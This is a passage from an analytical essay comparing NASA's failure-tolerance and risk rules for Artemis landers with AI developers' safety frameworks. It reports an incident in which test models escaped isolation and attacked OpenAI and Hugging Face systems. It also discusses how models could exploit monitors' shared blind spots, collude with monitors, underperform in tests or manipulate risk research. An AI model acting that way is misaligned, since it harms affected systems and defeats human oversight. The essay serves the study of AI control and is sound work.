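Starship is 52 metres tall, and its cabin is near the top. Astronauts will ride an elevator about 35 metres down to the surface. Spaceflight Now quotes the inspector general's finding that there is "no other method for the crew to enter the vehicle" from the surface if the elevator fails. Such a failure would leave the crew outside in spacesuits with a limited supply of air.

SpaceX addresses the one-failure rule with a robust elevator that has redundant mechanisms. Whether that is enough depends on how NASA counts failures. A second motor protects the crew if the first burns out, but not if the rail bends or the car jams.

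Suppose that each of two motors fails on 1 mission in 100, and that something jams the whole elevator on 1 mission in 500. The crew would be stranded on about 1 mission in 476, nearly always because of a jam, so adding more motors would hardly help. A separate way up that worked 90% of the time would reduce the risk to about 1 in 4,760.

If the crew had no other way up, an elevator with two motors would account for only about 8% of the 1 in 40 loss-of-crew risk that NASA allows for lunar operations. The lander could therefore meet its loss-of-crew limit with a single elevator, even though one jam could kill the crew. The failure-tolerance rule gives NASA a reason to ask for another way in, whatever the lander's total risk. NASA lists the elevator as a top risk and is working with SpaceX on alternatives, according to the audit passages that ArcaMax published.

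Tilt is one possible common cause. NASA wants the lander to come to rest within 8 degrees of vertical, because a greater tilt could affect equipment such as the hatch. The ground at the Moon's south pole is rugged, and the inspector general warned that a vehicle as tall as Starship might tip over. Blue Moon is 16 metres tall, compared with 7 metres for Apollo's lander.

### No rescue and limited tests

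NASA would have no way to rescue a crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. NASA had chosen not to require a rescue capability.

More equipment is critical on a Moon lander than on Starliner because the lander's crew cannot count on rescue. Starliner's astronauts could wait in the space station for months while NASA arranged another spacecraft. On the Moon, a stuck hatch or an engine that will not start could be fatal, so the failure-tolerance rule should cover equipment whose failure elsewhere would only end a mission early. A rescue capability would make the crew less dependent on that equipment, but NASA would probably need a second lander, fuelled and ready, and would have to trust it more than the one that had just failed.

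Each company must first land without a crew, but the test landers will differ from the ones that carry people. They do not need a life-support system or an airlock, and the Starship test lander does not need an elevator. The inspector general objected that this misses a chance to test how the elevator works on a slope and how lunar dust affects the life-support equipment. During Apollo, dust clogged filters and stuck to seals. The test landers will also be lighter and need less propellant, so the companies will not fully test the long series of refuelling flights that a crewed mission requires.

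The return from the surface will have even less testing. NASA's original contract did not require SpaceX's test lander to leave the lunar surface. NASA later added a lift-off and engine firing, but the lander does not have to reach orbit. Blue Origin's test includes reaching orbit. Neither company has to demonstrate the whole trip from the surface to a docking in lunar orbit, so the first Starship to complete it could have astronauts aboard.

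NASA officials said that leaving out life support was "a careful choice based on risk, cost, and schedule". That argument is reasonable for equipment that engineers can test well on Earth. It is less persuasive for the elevator, which is hard to trust because of the combination of slope, dust and low gravity.

A single test landing is useful mainly for learning how the hardware behaves, and it provides no such information about equipment that isn't on board.

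### The argument over Artemis IV

In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended that NASA revise its plans for Artemis III, which was then meant to be the first landing. Within days Isaacman changed the mission to a test in Earth orbit in 2027 and moved the landing to Artemis IV, in 2028. The Associated Press' *NASA revamps Artemis moon landing program to reduce flight gaps and risk* reported that he thought the new plan addressed the panel's concerns.

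The panel welcomed the change, but on 22 October 2026 it said it would soon recommend that NASA re-examine Artemis IV too. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, listed several things that would be new on that mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). No crew has landed at the south pole, where the slopes are steep and the Sun stays low. The landers need refuelling in space with extremely cold propellants, which nobody has demonstrated, and they will be the first to use such propellants on the lunar surface. Apollo's propellants ignited on contact with each other, and its crews had more ways to abort.

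Precourt wanted a detailed plan for ground and flight tests and "a more balanced approach to risk". The panel suggested that NASA reconsider what the mission should attempt and possibly the design of the whole system.

He also said that the latest estimate was about 22 launches to fuel one Starship landing. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that this was "way too high" and that the number would be 6 to 8. Phelan (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Says a Starship Moon Landing Needs 22 Launches*, writes that a former NASA administrator told Congress in 2025 that estimates ranged from 10 to 20. Nobody can settle the number until SpaceX has transferred propellant in orbit and measured how much boils away. The company planned a first demonstration of the transfer for early 2027.

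The number of refuelling flights matters more for the schedule than for the crew's safety. If each flight had a 98% chance of success, all 22 would succeed 64% of the time, compared with 85% for 8 flights. A failed tanker would usually delay the mission rather than endanger the crew, because SpaceX can refuel before the astronauts leave Earth. But 22 launches leave less time for tests, and delays could increase the pressure to waive requirements.

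The next day, Isaacman defended the programme's pace in a prepared speech, calling it a delusion that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). He pointed out that NASA had gone from the first crewed Apollo flight to a Moon landing in nine months. NASA intended to wait for test results before choosing between the two landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

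Isaacman was right that delay alone doesn't make a spacecraft safer, and both he and the panel wanted NASA to fly regularly. They disagreed about what should happen before the first crewed landing. Apollo flew in quick succession, but its crews tested the lander in Earth orbit and again in lunar orbit before the landing. NASA's plan includes the Earth-orbit test but only one uncrewed landing by each type of lander, and the lander doesn't have to return to lunar orbit. SpaceX planned its uncrewed landing for late 2027, which would leave little time to redesign anything before a crew flew in 2028.

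The panel's case for more testing is therefore stronger than Isaacman's general defence of flying often. Another uncrewed landing, with an elevator and a full ascent, would satisfy both, though it could make NASA miss the 2028 date. Isaacman wants to land before China does and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

### Letting companies argue their own case

NASA is also considering a different way to set safety requirements for such vehicles. *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that would let companies propose how to make a mission safe, without NASA first prescribing a level of failure tolerance.

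NASA would define a "risk posture", meaning the levels of risk it would accept for the crew and the mission's goals. The provider, which could be a company or part of NASA, would plan how to stay within those levels. NASA and the provider would agree on what evidence would be sufficient at each stage. The provider would then build an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that the mission meets the risk posture, and update it as the design matured. NASA would review the case, with independent technical reviewers taking part, before letting the project move to its next stage.

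Nobody can verify a risk level directly, so Dezfuli and colleagues propose using an argument instead. The guidance is a template that NASA could turn into binding rules.

Under this method, NASA would start with the acceptable risk and derive technical requirements from it, rather than impose failure-tolerance rules and a limit on the probability of losing the crew separately, as it does now. A provider could still offer two backups for the deorbit burn, but it could also argue for one backup and better testing.

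Starliner provides evidence on both sides. Boeing's capsule had to meet a prescribed two-failure rule, and for years nobody noticed that it didn't. If Boeing had been required to argue in one place that the deorbit burn was safe, with evidence for each step, someone might have seen the gap. An assurance case also suits unusual designs. No earlier programme needed a rule for a 35-metre elevator on the Moon, but an assurance case would require SpaceX to explain how the crew gets back inside.

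But the fixed rule also gave investigators a clear finding that Starliner could not make the burn after two failures. Under the framework, Boeing might have argued that its thrusters were reliable enough to need fewer backups. NASA would have had to judge that argument from tests that the investigation later concluded did not represent the mission's conditions well enough.

An assurance case also depends heavily on its reviewers. The company knows its vehicle better than NASA does and has reason to present it favourably. In commercial crew, NASA had trouble reviewing the evidence on time and agreeing on how to judge a single number. If NASA and the company also had to negotiate how much evidence was enough, schedule pressure could affect the standard as well as individual waivers.

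NASA could get most of the benefit without giving up the rule. It could keep one-failure tolerance as a minimum, with two-failure tolerance or a dissimilar backup for the trip home. It could also require an assurance case showing how the design meets these requirements and which common causes could disable the backups. This would leave companies less freedom than Dezfuli and colleagues propose, but it would give NASA's reviewers something definite to check when they cannot tell whether a company's risk estimate is right.

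## What the combination suggests for AI oversight

The companies that build the most advanced AI models already use an approach much like the one NASA is considering for its contractors. Each describes what would make a model dangerous, then argues from evidence that its models are safe enough to train, use and sell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published frameworks for making these arguments. The frameworks contain some fixed rules and call for some estimates of risk, but their provisions for accepting risk include neither a one-failure rule nor a limit like NASA's 1 in 270.

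### Thresholds, safeguards and numbers

The main fixed element is the capability threshold, a description of something a model could do that would make it dangerous without safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A threshold resembles a deterministic rule because it applies however likely misuse is. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to have safeguards ready, such as software that blocks dangerous requests, tighter security around the model, or monitoring of what it does.

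OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar pair, tracked and critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Described capabilities | High and Critical capabilities | Tracked and critical capability levels |
| What should follow | A "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely (a recommendation to the whole industry) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at High and during development at Critical | Safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, with a safety case at the critical level |
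| Who accepts the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance function |
| Maximum probability in the rules for accepting risk | None | None | None |

The numbers in the frameworks describe the size of a harm or the strength of a capability. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Like NASA's definition of a catastrophic event, these figures establish which harms count, but not how likely a company may allow them to be.

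OpenAI's governance framework comes closest to a loss-of-crew calculation. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It then sorts models into tiers by what they can do and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. For example, it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Anthropic (2026) says its regular Risk Reports "quantify risk", but its policy sets no numerical limit on that risk.

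The EU AI Act sets the legal requirements in Europe, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, based a template framework mainly on the code's third draft. The template has separate parts for estimating a risk and for deciding whether to accept it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is also organised by capability, including a model's ability to undermine human control.

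### How the fixed rules have loosened

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to NASA's older directives. It matched levels of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

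Anthropic kept some firm commitments. It will maintain at least its existing protections against its models helping with weapons, and it will delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument for safety. For models that might sabotage the company's own work, it promises to report its monitoring practices and the level of risk. NASA also relaxed its failure-tolerance rule when the rule became too burdensome, but kept a minimum for every function.

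OpenAI's 2025 framework has a stricter rule on paper. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical, the company's first at that level, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

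The rule did some good, because it led OpenAI to declare publicly that the model was dangerous. But the halt lasts only until the company specifies adequate safeguards, and the company itself decides what is adequate. The second announcement came only 25 days after the first.

### Whether to set a maximum probability

NASA's safety panel asked for numerical limits in 2009 because otherwise each programme could decide for itself what "sufficiently safe" meant. AI developers have the same problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. One company might accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per year and another only 1 in a million, and nobody outside could tell. If companies stated their limits, outsiders could see the difference and a regulator could add up the risks. For example, if five companies each ran an independent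 risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the public would face a total risk of about 1 in 200 per year.

The argument against a limit is that nobody can calculate these probabilities reliably. Before *Challenger*, NASA had the records of thousands of solid-fuel rockets, and estimates of the shuttle's risk still differed by a factor of 1,000. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and they have to estimate what people will try to do as well as what a model can do. Anthropic dropped an early requirement for a sixfold buffer between its tests and a dangerous level of capability because it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. In February 2026 it said that ruling out a threshold for automated AI research had become more subjective than it would like. Google also expects "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments. A limit might therefore favour the company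 with the most optimistic analysts.

A compromise is to use a tolerable probability to decide where the capability thresholds should be, then test models against the thresholds. Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone carries out a mass-casualty attack with a model's help. Analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year, and expect the safeguards to miss 1 attempt in 100. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds once it gets past the safeguards, the annual risk is roughly

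20 × 1/100 × *p*.

To keep this below 1 in 1,000, *p* must be no higher than 1 in 200. The threshold would be the capability level at which a model raises *p* to 1 in 200. If there were really 200 attempts a year, the threshold would have to be set where *p* reaches 1 in 2,000.

This is a small event tree, like those NASA uses, and putting its inputs in a formula doesn't make them more certain. But it lets anyone see which assumptions the threshold depends on and argue about them. The developer then has to test for a capability, which is difficult but more manageable than proving an annual probability of catastrophe.

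The compromise has the same weakness as a limit on ascent risk alone. A developer could release a model with which half of the unblocked attempts would succeed if it claimed that its safeguards missed only 1 attempt in 10,000. Even a model this dangerous would comply as long as that claim was right. NASA limits this kind of dependence with fixed rules, and five of its practices might transfer to AI. Developers already follow or recommend parts of several of these practices, but the proposal to apply them as rules is an inference from the spaceflight record.

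### Surviving the failure of any one safeguard

The first possible rule is that the failure of a single safeguard must not lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is good evidence for it. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced to reveal everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to attack.

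EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the incident showed isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes several layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring. In 2024, Anthropic had planned four layers against misuse, from controls on who could use a model to rapid repairs when someone found a way around the filters.

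But a company can use layers of safeguards without being required to. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, "one or more" claims must address each known path to severe harm, so a single claim could be enough. That claim might be that monitoring would catch the model, or that the model has no access to the systems it would need. A one-failure rule would require OpenAI to show that something else would still prevent the harm if that claim were wrong.

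NASA's way of counting failures would apply fairly well to AI oversight. Evaluators could switch off one safeguard at a time and try to cause the harm despite the others. Two monitors on the same servers would count as one if a single fault could stop both. In the July tests, OpenAI had deliberately removed some protection, so the remaining safeguards should have been able to tolerate another failure.

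However, AI safeguards are harder than hardware to classify as working or failed. A valve opens or sticks, but a monitor may catch 99% of harmful acts and miss the rest. A company could satisfy the rule with two weak layers that would both often fail. Each layer therefore needs its own minimum standard, which makes the rule depend on estimates again. OpenAI's framework already calls for a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a level it must reach.

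Extra layers also cost money. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, and companies will be tempted to cut such overhead, as Constellation's engineers cut mass. For Constellation, the first backup was worth having under almost any assumptions, but the second often was not. Requiring systems to tolerate at least one failure is therefore easier to defend than requiring many layers.

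### Emergency shutdown

OpenAI can halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company also trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. NASA would treat an emergency stop like a launch abort system, counting it fully in the risk estimate but not at all toward the failure-tolerance rule.

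That makes sense for harms that happen quickly. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so if staff take ten minutes to notice a problem and decide what to do, the model has more than ten and a half minutes to act. Stopping it does not recover data it has already sent or repair a system it has damaged. OpenAI reserves its main risk categories for harms that people feel immediately or cannot remedy, so stopping the model after the harm will usually be too late.

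A shutdown system also depends on the monitor that detects the problem. Suppose the monitor misses 1 harmful act in 100 and the shutdown mechanism fails 1 time in 1,000. Together they fail to stop about 1 harmful act in 91. Even a perfect shutdown mechanism would improve that only to 1 in 100, because the acts the monitor misses would never trigger a shutdown.

On the other hand, turning off an AI model is usually safe, whereas a rocket cannot stop halfway to orbit. Denying all credit for shutdown could discourage companies from relying on one of their simplest protections. NASA considers a capsule tolerant of a failure if its crew can return early and land normally before the failure harms them. This suggests that an AI safeguard should count as prevention if it blocks an action before it takes effect, but not if it stops the model after the damage. Shutdown will also become less safe as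 hospitals, power companies and others come to depend on models.

### Monitors that miss the same things

Suppose a company uses two monitors, each of which misses 1 harmful act in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 1 act in 10,000. If 20% of each monitor's misses are ones that the other shares, the calculation is the same as for the beta factor in Constellation's electronics:

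(0.8 × 1/100)² + 0.2 × 1/100 ≈ 1/480.

The table compares two ways to improve on this. One adds a third similar monitor, and the other adds a different kind of safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 but shares none of the monitors' weaknesses.

| Misses that the monitors share | Two monitors | Three similar monitors | Two monitors and a different safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
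| 5% | 1 in 1,690 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 16,900 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,990 |

The different safeguard fails ten times as often as a monitor, but it is much more valuable than another monitor unless the monitors almost never miss the same things. It could be a restriction that keeps the model out of the systems it would need, or a requirement that a person approve certain actions.

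The 20% is only an illustration. The 1990 experiment tested separately written programs and did not measure how often AI monitors fail together. Monitors built from similar models and trained on similar data might well share more misses. A developer could measure the overlap by giving both monitors the same harmful acts, which would be far easier than flying 808 crewed missions. About 1,440 acts with no joint miss would show with 95% confidence that the monitors jointly miss fewer than 1 in 480. Showing the same for 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such acts.

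How monitors are connected matters as well as how many there are. In 2024 Anthropic described one possible arrangement in which a simple model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a more advanced one. If each misses 1 harmful act in 100, the arrangement misses about 1 in 50, because an act gets through if either model fails to recognise it. The second model should reduce false alarms but adds missed acts, just as a second valve in line on a pipe protects against one kind of failure and adds to the other. Someone who only counted the monitors would wrongly think the system had double protection against missed acts. The arrangement does save money, and Anthropic planned other layers as well.

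Requiring different kinds of safeguards would not guarantee that they are independent. People who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them carefully. A capable model might also find one method that defeats several safeguards. OpenAI lists collusion between a model and the models overseeing it among the dangers it is studying, and a monitor built from the same model would be a poor backup if they colluded. The table's figure of 1 in 4,800 is therefore a best case.

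### Outside agreement to exemptions

A NASA programme manager needs the Technical Authorities' agreement to leave a hazard without failure tolerance. At AI companies, the executives who benefit most from a release can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and appoints the group that reviews the evidence, although the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They also need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google's framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

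Outsiders have a growing role in AI oversight. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their findings. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI also set up procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest.

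These reviewers can criticise a decision, but under both companies' policies executives still make it. Anthropic recommends that the industry go further and let third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants public institutions to evaluate models before release. Neither proposal is specifically about exemptions from a fixed rule, which is where NASA's practice is most relevant.

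Requiring outside agreement to waive a rule has an uneven record even at NASA. Headquarters granted the booster-joint waiver, and the shuttle later accumulated more than 3,000 others. An outside reviewer of an AI model would know less about it than its developer and would face pressure when a delay was expensive. A company that gave an outsider a veto could also lose ground to competitors that didn't, which is a reason to put the requirement in law.

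The booster-joint waiver lacked a limit that would have cancelled it when the erosion got worse. OpenAI has a partial version of such a limit. Under its governance framework, it records foreseeable conditions in which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. Those conditions would be more useful if they were binding. For example, a company's permission to run a model with only one barrier between it and the internet could end automatically if any model got past that barrier in a test. The company would then need outside agreement to renew the permission.

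### Estimates that rank risks but do not prove safety

In the monitor table, the chance that both monitors miss an act rises more than eightfold between the 5% row and the 50% row. But in each of those rows, adding a different kind of safeguard is better than adding a third monitor, so a developer can choose between these options without knowing the true overlap.

Ranking unrelated dangers is harder than comparing two capsule designs, whose risk estimates often share the same errors. Estimates of the risk from terrorists and the risk from a model sabotaging its developer have little in common. Suppose analysts put the terrorism risk at 1 in 10,000 but think it could be as high as 1 in 100, and put the sabotage risk at 1 in 2,000 and no higher than 1 in 1,000. Sabotage is five times more likely by the central estimates, but terrorism is ten times more likely by the upper limits. A company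 that published only the central estimates would hide the possibility that terrorism is the greater danger.

For the same reason, a favourable estimate or test result should not be enough to approve a model. Under its framework, Google considers a model acceptable for development and release if its assessment finds that the model reaches none of the thresholds, so the decision relies heavily on that assessment. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to elicit its abilities. A model might also perform worse in a test than it could. NASA's approach would require some safeguards even for a model that appeared to be below every threshold.

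Safety cases could combine test results with other evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It regards full safety cases as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face to the same degree.

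A developer could reasonably complain that if no estimate is ever sufficient, it will never know when it has done enough. NASA reduces that problem by setting a specific loss-of-crew probability threshold and a specific failure-tolerance rule, so a programme can tell when it has met both.

### Where the comparison with spaceflight breaks down

Unlike a valve, an AI model may act against its safeguards, so its failures need not follow the averages that a developer measures in tests. Suppose the two monitors with 20% overlap share their misses because neither can recognise one unusual kind of act, which makes up 1 in 500 test cases. In testing, both miss about 1 act in 480. If a model in use chose that kind of act 1 time in 20, both would miss about 1 act in 20, and if it chose only that kind, both would miss every act, even though the monitors were no worse than before. This could happen without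 a deliberate plan, since training that rewards success could favour whatever the monitors fail to catch.

The evidence may also be unreliable. Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that analysts would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated it, a problem that doesn't arise with a booster seal. Adversarial testing is a better guide than average performance, and OpenAI suggests testing monitors against a model trained to be as adversarial as possible. Even then, a monitor that passes might fail against a stronger attack.

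AI developers have few records of failure, and those records go out of date quickly. The shuttle flew 135 times with the same basic design, whereas AI developers replace their models often, and each new model may have abilities the last one lacked. Their frameworks change too, with Anthropic issuing nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and Google DeepMind listing four versions of its framework from May 2024 to April 2026. Developers can partly make up for the shortage of records by running thousands of tests cheaply. But the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

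NASA certifies a spacecraft for particular missions, and its engineers can list what the vehicle has to do on each one, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A company could still certify a model for stated conditions, such as internal research without internet access, and reassess it when the conditions change. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a similar reassessment when a new feature or form of access means an earlier assessment no longer applies.

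Competition also affects AI rules, whereas NASA does not relax its safety requirements for a lander when another country's lander is less safe. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, though it must stay more protective than that developer and must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google considers what other public models can do when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. This reasoning has some force, because one more dangerous model adds less risk when people can already get another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer influences everyone's standard.

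Finally, astronauts are trained volunteers who know that they may die, and the director of Johnson Space Center has to agree to certain risks on their behalf. Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have not agreed to the risk, and no official inside an AI company has a similar duty to speak for them. An AI catastrophe could also harm far more people. With four people aboard, a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 270 means an average of about 0.015 deaths per mission. A catastrophe that would kill 5,000 people would need a probability of 1 in 337,500 to give the same average, before any allowance for the lack of consent. If that were an annual limit, it would take about a million years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a model met it.
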